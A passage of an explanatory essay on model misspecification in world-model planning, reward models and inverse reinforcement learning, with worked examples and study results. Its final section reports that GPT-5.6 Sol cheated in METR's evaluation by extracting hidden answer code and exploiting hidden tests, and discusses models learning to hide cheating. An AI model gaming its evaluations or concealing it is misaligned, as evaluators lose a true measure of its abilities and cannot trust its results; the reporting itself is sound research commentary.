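The case for value-aware training is therefore strongest when the model is too simple to predict everything and the task is stable. In a small environment with a deliberately coarse model class, Farahmand and colleagues found that it gave smaller value errors and higher returns than likelihood training. But Wei and colleagues report that TOM, a reweighting method, did significantly better than a value-aware method in all but one of the environments tested.

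### Training the model and the policy together

Another way to deal with the circularity is to give the model and the policy the same objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, run the policy inside the learned model and add up a modified reward, discounted in the usual way:

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

Here r is the ordinary reward, which must be positive, p is the true probability of the transition and q is the model's. The second term penalises the policy for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality, so the policy has less to gain from exploiting the model's errors. For any model and any policy, the expected total is provably never greater than the logarithm of the policy's true expected return, so raising the total raises the guaranteed minimum for the true return.

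The best model under this objective is not always the true one. Suppose a task has one step and gives a reward of 1 or 3 with equal probability. With the true probabilities, the objective is 0.55. If the model instead gives the reward of 3 a probability of 75 per cent, the objective rises to 0.69, which is the logarithm of the true average reward of 2. This optimistic model makes good outcomes more common during training, which can help the policy find them, and the penalty stops the optimism from inflating the objective. With the ordinary reward, the same model would overestimate the return.

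In practice p is unknown, so the method estimates p/q with a classifier that distinguishes real transitions from the model's, as developers can do for importance weights. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is the best possible. The practical algorithm follows the theory loosely, but it performed about as well as earlier model-based methods overall, and better on some tasks where rewards were hard to find.

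Training a model and policy on a shared objective can still get stuck with a poor combination of the two. Lambert and colleagues note that another approach, passing the reward signal back through the planner to the model, solves the mismatch in theory but has been hard to scale to complex systems. Joint training also ties the model to one reward, so, as with value-aware training, the model may not work well on new tasks.

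### When the least accurate model planned best

Much of the work in 2026 concerns *latent world models*, dynamics models that operate on compressed images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and a predictor forecasts the next embedding from the current one and an action. Given an image of the goal, the planner searches for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the goal's. Poor planning results can therefore come from the encoder, the predictor, the measure of closeness, the search or the test setup.

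*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduced one such model, LeWorldModel, on TwoRoom, a simulated arena where a point moves between two rooms through a door. Each column of the table compares three trained models on the same 50 episodes. One-step error is relative to the error of predicting that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps ahead | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 allowed |
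|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' model | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Planning with more accurate models reached more of the near goals, but for distant goals the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. In the 50 episodes that allowed 50 steps, planning with the original developers' model failed in 23 where the early reproduction succeeded, and succeeded in only 2 where the early reproduction failed. Planning with the two more accurate models also ended farther from the goal, on average, than taking random actions.

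In this comparison, the least accurate model took one past frame as input and the other two took three, so the difference could come from the number of frames rather than from accuracy. Singh also trained each reproduction with only one random seed.

The paper also shows how easily the evaluation can mislead. Changing only how the goal was constructed cut the score of the original developers' model from 84 to 8 per cent on the same episodes. A normalisation layer inflated the validation loss by a factor of up to 300, which hid that training was going well.

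### Whether the planner's objective was at fault

A second paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), argues that the problem lay in the planner's cost rather than the predictor. The corrected model's forecasts stayed useful for at least 75 steps, with only 19 per cent of the error that came from assuming nothing moves, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead. But the cost was the squared distance between embeddings, which was a poor guide to real distance. Across 7,140 pairs of positions, the distance between embeddings stopped rising once the positions were about 80 units apart and fell slightly beyond about 120, in an arena roughly 192 units across. Far from the goal, moving further away could therefore lower the cost.

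To test this, Singh replaced only the cost and kept the trained model, the search and the episodes the same.

| Cost used by the planner | Corrected reproduction | Original developers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions decoded from the embeddings | 88% | 70% |
| Learned estimate of the steps needed | 98% | 34% |

The goals were 100 steps ahead, and the robot had 150 steps to reach them. Because everything else stayed fixed, this comparison is much stronger evidence than the one between three models. The learned cost estimated spatial distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but it did better on the corrected reproduction. It was about 24 per cent higher for journeys where the wall between the rooms blocked the direct path and the robot had to go round by the door.

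The learned cost did worse on the original developers' model because it had to score predicted embeddings. When Singh trained it only on real frames, its error rose by 74 per cent on that model's predictions and by 3 per cent on the corrected model's. The 34 per cent in the table comes from a version also trained on predicted embeddings.

Singh claims that the most accurate predictor becomes the best planner once the cost is sound. The more accurate of the two models did better with both new costs, but Singh doesn't report how the early reproduction, which had originally planned best, did with either, so the claim remains untested for that model. The results also come from only one environment, and decoding positions works only if a simple formula can read the state from the embedding.

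TwoRoom also provides a case of misspecification, because in the early runs the predictor received only one of the five actions taken between frames. Its training loss stopped improving after the first pass through the data. Supplying all five actions and correcting the scaling of the inputs cut the held-out loss by a factor of 36 relative to one of these runs. But success on distant goals under the planner's original cost fell from 66 to 26 per cent, apparently because that cost ordered distances less well in the corrected model. Singh's two papers differ on whether the earlier model saw one frame or three, so the comparison doesn't settle the question of the confound.

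### Which prediction errors reach the plan

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested how the location of a model's errors affects success in a small grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the decision, and the other six describe colours and moving distractors. The researchers varied the errors on the two groups separately in 48 models with artificial noise, and ran 300 episodes with each model. Two models had total errors within 1 per cent of each other, but one succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the other 37 per cent, because the less successful model's errors fell on the six numbers that affect the decision.

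Across these 48 models and seven learned ones, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. The second correlation is strong partly because the planner was set up to ignore the irrelevant numbers and use the exact value of every state. Among the seven learned models, neither error measure ranked the planners reliably.

When the researchers changed the task so that a colour showed which of two goals was safe, a model with noise on that colour fell from 97 to 82 per cent. Another model, with slightly more total error, stayed at 97 per cent. A model that ignores a variable because one task doesn't need it can therefore fail at the next. This supports the objection to value-aware models, although the experiment didn't train any.

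Their attempts at weighted training also show that reweighting can do harm. Giving more weight to the relevant numbers lowered success from 75 to 35 per cent. Leaving the irrelevant ones out of the loss lowered it to 4 per cent, because the model's imagined states drifted away from its training data. Giving more weight to key pickups and door openings raised success to 79 per cent, but the difference is within the noise. Weighting parts of the prediction can damage the states that the model feeds back to itself. Weighting rare, important situations is closer to the input weights covered earlier.

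In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks, with three training seeds and three planning seeds each. In PushT, where the planner pushes a block to a target, the first extra pass through the data cut one-step error by 32 per cent and raised success from 90 to 94.4 per cent. Four more passes cut the error by another 11 per cent, but success rose by only 0.2 points. Over the 15 models saved after the first pass, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In TwoRoom, another of the tasks, error fell by 93 per cent, but success also fell, by 0.7 points.

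The PushT evaluations may have missed small benefits from later accuracy gains. Each used 50 test episodes and, by the paper's own estimate, couldn't detect effects below about 4 to 7 points. But a ceiling on success doesn't fully explain the lack of measured improvement. In regions with little training data, success began at 80 per cent, peaked at 89 after the first pass and ended at 87.5. Increasing these regions' share of the training data from 27 to 44 per cent also had no detectable effect on planning there.

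The controls matter as much as the correlation. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the same model scored between 58 and 84 per cent depending on the planning seed. Prediction error on TwoRoom fell by 92 per cent after training with an extra objective, but it fell by 93 per cent after ordinary training for the same number of passes.

### Locating the fault

A planner needs its model to rank the options correctly, as with the three routes earlier, and ordinary prediction error doesn't measure that directly. An error shared by every option often leaves the ranking unchanged, while smaller errors in the differences between options can reverse it.

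In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split prediction error into a part shared by all plans from the same starting state and a part that differs between plans. They tested four families of latent world models on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidate plans per state, and carried out every plan in the simulator. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so neither correction is always better. Shared error can matter when the planner measures distance to a fixed goal.

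Replacing LeWorldModel's predicted outcomes with embeddings of the real ones raised the rank correlation between the planner's cost and the true physical error from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, which involves moving a jointed arm, and from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT. Much of the mismatch on these tasks therefore came from the predictor. On the cube task, the correlation stayed near zero even with the real outcomes, so a perfect predictor wouldn't have fixed the problem, which had to be in the representation or the measure of distance to the goal.

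Better comparisons between actions don't always produce better control. In 72 training runs, Min and colleagues improved some measures of how models respond to actions, but they couldn't confirm a gain when the models controlled the simulated systems. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from a related idea. They found that prediction error was often lower for a slightly altered action than for the recorded one, although the altered action led farther from the recorded outcome. Penalising this mismatch in training raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 67 to 72 per cent on Reacher and from 59 to 65 per cent on the cube task. The researchers tested fixed trained models with five planning seeds, so these figures don't measure how much the results vary between training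 runs.

None of these studies shows that misspecification is the usual cause of poor planning. The most direct way to find the cause is to change one component at a time:

| Change only | If planning improves, suspect |
|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes, replaced with real ones | The predictor |
| The cost, replaced with true distance or steps to the goal | The planner's objective |
| The search, with more candidates or a longer horizon | Too little search, or too short a horizon |
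| The predictor's model class, with the same data and loss | Misspecification |
| The amount of relevant data | Noise or poor coverage |

If replacing the predictions helps, the last two changes can show why the predictor is wrong. If a larger search improves the predicted results but worsens the real ones, this suggests that the planner is exploiting errors in the model or the cost function.

### Selecting a model for planning

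A developer choosing between models should first set the tasks, planner, cost function, horizon and number of steps allowed. They can still use one-step error to rule out models that barely predict better than assuming nothing moves, but with care, because the early LeWorldModel reproduction was close to that level and planned well. They should also check errors over several steps, on recent data and at rare events that can decide the outcome. In the key-and-door task, a model was trained on random movements in which the agent almost never picked up a key. The model's average errors looked acceptable, but the agent never reached the goal when planning with it.

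The main test is to run each remaining model with the planner in the real environment or a trustworthy simulator, using the same starting states for every model. Estimating success rates precisely takes many episodes. If two models succeed about 90 per cent of the time, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 6 points with 50 separate episodes each, and 1.5 points with 800 each. Using the same episodes for both models usually reduces the standard error. Comparing training methods, and not just two finished models, also requires several training seeds.

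If trying out plans is expensive or dangerous, the developer can start with recorded data and restrict the planner to actions similar to the recorded ones. The developer should then compare the return the model predicted with the return earned in a small, supervised trial. If predictions are consistently too high for the selected plans but about right for recorded behaviour, the planner is probably exploiting the model's errors. A stronger penalty for uncertainty or more data on the selected plans would then help more than lowering the model's average error.

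When several models plan equally well, the most accurate one is the safer choice if the tasks may change, though a simpler value-aware model may be enough if the tasks will stay the same. Either way, the developer should repeat the test after changing the planner, its objective or its horizon, and after each round of training on new data, because the policy may then reach states that the earlier test didn't cover.

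## Reward models and other objectives that depart from their purpose

In the TwoRoom arena, replacing only the planner's cost function greatly improved its results, which suggests that the main problem was its objective rather than the dynamics model. A system can score well and still serve its purpose badly for three reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

### Misspecification, wrong objectives and mislearned aims

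Under *misspecification*, the objective would serve the goal if the model could meet it everywhere, but the model can't. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. If the truth is y = x², least squares gives the line x − 0.17 for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 5x − 6.17 for inputs spread evenly from 2 to 3. Each line is the best fit for its own data, but at x = 2.5 the first line predicts 2.3 when the true value is 6.25.

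A model can meet a *wrong objective* perfectly and still miss the goal. Suppose a news site wants to recommend its most useful article but trains a model to predict clicks. Four articles have usefulness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they get 1, 5, 3 and 4 clicks per hundred readers. A model that predicts clicks perfectly ranks the second article first, which has a sensational headline, although the third and fourth are more useful.

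A *mislearned aim*, often called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when the objective is right on the training data but the system learns a different aim that fits those data equally well. Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching the reception desk, and in every training building the desk stands beside a blue door. A robot that learns to go to blue doors earns the full reward in training, but in a building where the blue door leads to a storeroom, it goes to the storeroom instead of the desk.

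To tell these apart, a developer can compare the model's score with how well its results meet the goal, first on cases like the training data and then on new ones. If the model scores badly on the cases that matter, the cause may be misspecification, noise or poor training. A good score with poor results on the same cases suggests that the objective is wrong. If both are good in training but the results get worse in new conditions, the system may have learned a different aim, or it may be incompetent in those conditions. A robot that heads straight for the storeroom has probably learned the wrong aim, while one that wanders about probably hasn't learned to navigate in the new conditions.

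### What weights, capacity and optimisation do

| Change | Misspecification | Wrong objective | Mislearned aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Can move errors to where they do less harm | Helps only if someone knows which outcomes mislead | Has nothing to act on if both aims fit every example |
| More capacity | Can remove the errors, given enough data and the right inputs | Can make results worse | Doesn't by itself favour the right aim |
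| Stronger optimisation | Gets closer to the best fit in the class | Raises the score, possibly at the goal's expense | Makes the system better at pursuing whichever aim it learned |
| Usual remedy | A richer class, or weights | A different objective or better labels | Training cases in which the aims differ |

The news site example shows that added capacity can make decisions worse. Suppose a small model can fit only a straight line and predicts clicks from an article's depth, which here equals its usefulness. Least squares gives 1.5 + 0.7 × depth, with a mean squared error of 1.6, and the site recommends the most useful article. Adding a marker for sensational headlines, like the marker that helped the depot, cuts the error to zero, but the site then recommends the sensational article, which has a usefulness of 2 instead of 4.

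The small model did well only because it had no access to the feature that made clicks misleading. If the headline marker had been its only input, it would have recommended the sensational article from the start, and extra capacity would have done no further harm. More capacity can therefore increase the harm from a wrong objective, but doesn't always do so.

Reweighting could help the site if someone knew that sensational headlines inflate clicks. They could give the second article zero weight, and the small model's line would then match usefulness exactly. For the robot, going to the desk and going to the blue door both earn full reward in every training building, so no choice of weights can favor one aim over the other. If the desk and the blue door were apart in one training building out of fifty, going to the blue door would sometimes fail, and extra weight on that building could matter.

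Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. In a mild case, suppose 100 candidates have normally distributed values, and each candidate's score is its value plus independent noise of the same spread. On average, the top scorer's score is 3.5 standard deviations of value above the mean, but its value is only 1.8 above. Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, and choosing from more candidates helps further. The planner that picked overvalued plans had a related problem with noise. The problem is more severe on the news site, where selecting more strongly for clicks makes the recommendation less useful, and measuring clicks more precisely doesn't help.

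### How preference pairs become an objective

Reward models bring misspecification and wrong objectives together. Developers use these models to train a language model when they can't write down a formula for a good response. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the usual Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability that the annotator prefers response 1:

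e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the corresponding training loss for each pair:

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, so a reward model is trained for predictive accuracy.

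A reward model can also be misspecified in a way that a larger network can't fix. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single score per response can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts that annotators will split 50-50 on every pair.

The language model, or policy, then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model is the policy's objective, every error in fitting the annotators' preferences becomes an error in that objective. The preferences may also depart from the goal, for example if annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A larger reward model may reproduce such preferences more faithfully, and a more capable policy may find more of the responses that the reward model overvalues.

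In tests by Malik and colleagues, larger reward models generally agreed better with the benchmark's labels, which they attribute to stronger base models. On mathematics, however, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat Llama-based ones with 70 billion parameters. These results support the claim that capacity reduces fitting error, but they don't test whether it worsens the effects of a wrong objective. Testing that would require enlarging the model while keeping a flawed objective fixed.

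### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. This measure gives trivial differences between responses the same weight as important ones. It also depends on where the pairs come from, and a benchmark's responses may be quite different from the policy's.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied a further problem, which is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives the better of two responses with probability p, and the reward model scores them r₁ and r₂. The slope of the average reward, as the policy's log-odds for the better response change, is

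p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂),

and the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)². With p at one-half, a score difference of 1 gives a slope of 0.25, and a difference of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.0025. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, but the policy learns a hundred times more slowly from one than from the other. The slope is also small if the policy almost never produces one of the responses, however far apart the scores are.

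More training doesn't fully make up for scores that are too close. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty for departing from the original policy, equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the optimum, the odds of the better response (with score r₁) over the worse one (with score r₂) are e^((r₁ − r₂)/λ) times their original value. With λ = 0.05, a difference of 0.01 raises the probability of the better response only from 50 to 55 per cent, while a difference of 1 makes it almost certain.

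Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance makes the slope small, and Razin and colleagues showed that it also keeps the slope from growing quickly during training.

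They then proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. With 100 possible responses, a reward model that scores the best response far above the rest and ranks the other 99 in reverse order gets only 2 per cent of the pairs right, but it still moves the policy towards the best response. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every response, which no real language model has.

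### Experiments with reinforcement learning and best-of-N

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label all the preference pairs. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public data set. They also made a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between scores. The table shows four of these six models and the true reward, with all scores converted to a common scale.

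| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the data set's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the data set's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

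The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general, because they come from only six models, one of them built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship with accuracy can change depending on which models are selected.

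For the first couple of passes, one of the reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with a reward model than with direct training, and sometimes fell. Low variance thus slows the policy's learning, which is a separate problem from low accuracy leading it toward the wrong objective. Among four publicly available reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the language model.

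Best-of-N selection depends much more directly on accuracy. The language model writes N responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This process uses no gradient, so the distances between scores don't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick from 16 responses, on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average performance on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their accuracy on Malik and colleagues' benchmark. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to find the one correct response among four.

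They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. When the reward model's training matched the policy's, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results, close to the 60.3 that a simpler method achieved with the same preference data. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy. For example, reward models built on Llama Instruct often failed to improve a policy that started from Tulu, despite their high benchmark scores and even though Llama Instruct and Tulu descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

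Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results wouldn't show a decline late in training. They don't establish why lineage matters, but it is possibly because a reward model scores responses more reliably when they resemble those of its own base model. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model. A developer can add a cheaper check by collecting preferences on the policy's own responses, measuring both accuracy and reward variance on them, and running a short trial. Something other than the reward model has to evaluate the trial's responses, or the same errors will affect both training and evaluation.

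### When a small reward error allows a large regret

If a reward model is never off by more than ε, the policy with the highest learned reward has a true average reward at most 2ε below the best, because the model can overvalue the chosen policy by ε and undervalue the best one by ε. But developers measure the average error on a sample. If one kind of response makes up 0.1 per cent of the sample, the model could overvalue that kind by 10 and still have an average error of only 0.01. Strong optimisation could then make the policy produce that kind of response most of the time.

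Keeping the policy close to the data limits this. Suppose developers consider only policies that make no response more than C times as common as it is in the sample, and choose the one with the highest learned reward. Its regret relative to the best policy under the same limit is at most 2Cε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 for C = 10 and 2 for C = 100, which rules nothing out if rewards lie between −1 and 1. The penalty on departing from the original policy also discourages making responses much more common, but it limits an average divergence and doesn't strictly cap how common a response can become.

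The size of an error is also hard to judge without a scale. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that a reward function and its opposite can be arbitrarily close if the rewards are small enough. If two responses are worth 0.01 and −0.01 and the model swaps these values, each error is only 0.02, but the ranking is reversed. The regret is small in absolute terms but large relative to the range of possible rewards. They therefore use a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the ranking of policies and puts both rewards on a common scale. This distance is zero only when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

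Even then, the consequences of an error in the reward depend on the environment. An error about a state that no policy can reach does no harm, but the same error may be disastrous where that state is easy to reach. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) explains that reward error therefore gives no bound on performance unless the environment is known.

### Good predictions of behaviour and wrong values

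*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from people's actions instead of asking for their preferences, so it needs a model of how their values lead to those actions. Steinhardt argues that if this model is misspecified, it can predict actions well and still give the wrong values. Training scores the model on how well it predicts actions, because the data doesn't include values, so a variable named "utility" may not match what people want. For example, a model of drink purchases that leaves out the temperature might attribute the preference for cold drinks to something else that varies with the weather, or treat people's choices as more random than they are.

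In a follow-up, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly, while one that includes the goal but has the timing wrong on two days predicts only 98 per cent. They suggest concentrating on predictions closely tied to the reward, which is a form of reweighting. The model that includes the goal scores higher once day 100 counts more than twice as much as an ordinary day.

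They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she chose rationally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. Another model allowed for a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar pattern in simulated decision problems, including driving. Wrongly assuming near-rational behaviour reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than irrational behaviour did when the model accounted for it.

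Commenters on Steinhardt's post raise several objections. One blames the data, arguing that a well-specified model also goes wrong with too few examples, and a misspecified one goes wrong when the examples aren't varied enough. Another makes a version of the argument that scale removes misspecification: a learner capable of studying human values would notice that a line doesn't fit a curve and try other models. Steinhardt proposes requiring good predictions under many hypothetical conditions, including ones that never occur in the data, but a third commenter doubts that this avoids misspecification.

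More varied data would help with the 99 days. If a short cut to the goal appeared, someone who wanted the goal would take it, while someone who enjoyed the work would carry on. Letting the learner choose its own model of human behaviour is less promising, because a person who always picks the best option by one set of values acts exactly like one who always picks the worst option by the opposite values. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't recover both the values and the behavioural model from one data set by looking for the simplest combination.

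Researchers disagree about how much a small mistake in the behavioural model matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that even a slight mistake of the worst kind can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But if the likelihood has a single, sharply curved peak, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown this condition to hold in typical cases, and that real data often fit many reward functions equally well. They find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The proportional bound therefore gives a condition to check, but doesn't yet justify trusting inferred rewards.

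Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his actions correctly across a wide range of conditions, but he may smoke only because he is addicted. More data on his behaviour, a larger model or different weights would not correct this mistake, because predicting behaviour is the wrong objective for learning what he values. Some researchers propose relying on the choices people make after careful reflection, which changes the objective, but Steinhardt and Evans say the idea is still hard to turn into a practical and safe algorithm.

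### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a score can depart from its purpose. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

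| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The interval in the middle row is very wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

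Limited capacity can't explain the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours, because both estimates come from the same model and the same attempts, scored under different rules. Finding a hidden test suite also takes skill, so a more capable model might cheat more successfully. The model may still have cheated on some tasks because it couldn't solve them honestly. But a score that counts those attempts as successes is the wrong objective for anyone who wants to know what the model can do.

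The measurement doesn't show why the model cheats. Its training may have rewarded cheating directly, or it may have trained on tasks where passing the tests always coincided with solving the problem, and so learned to pass tests. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Penalising every detected attempt would bring the score closer to its purpose, but it would also reward cheating that nobody detects. METR says it might worry more about future models that showed far fewer signs of cheating, because they might have learned to hide it. It sees a useful safeguard in OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.
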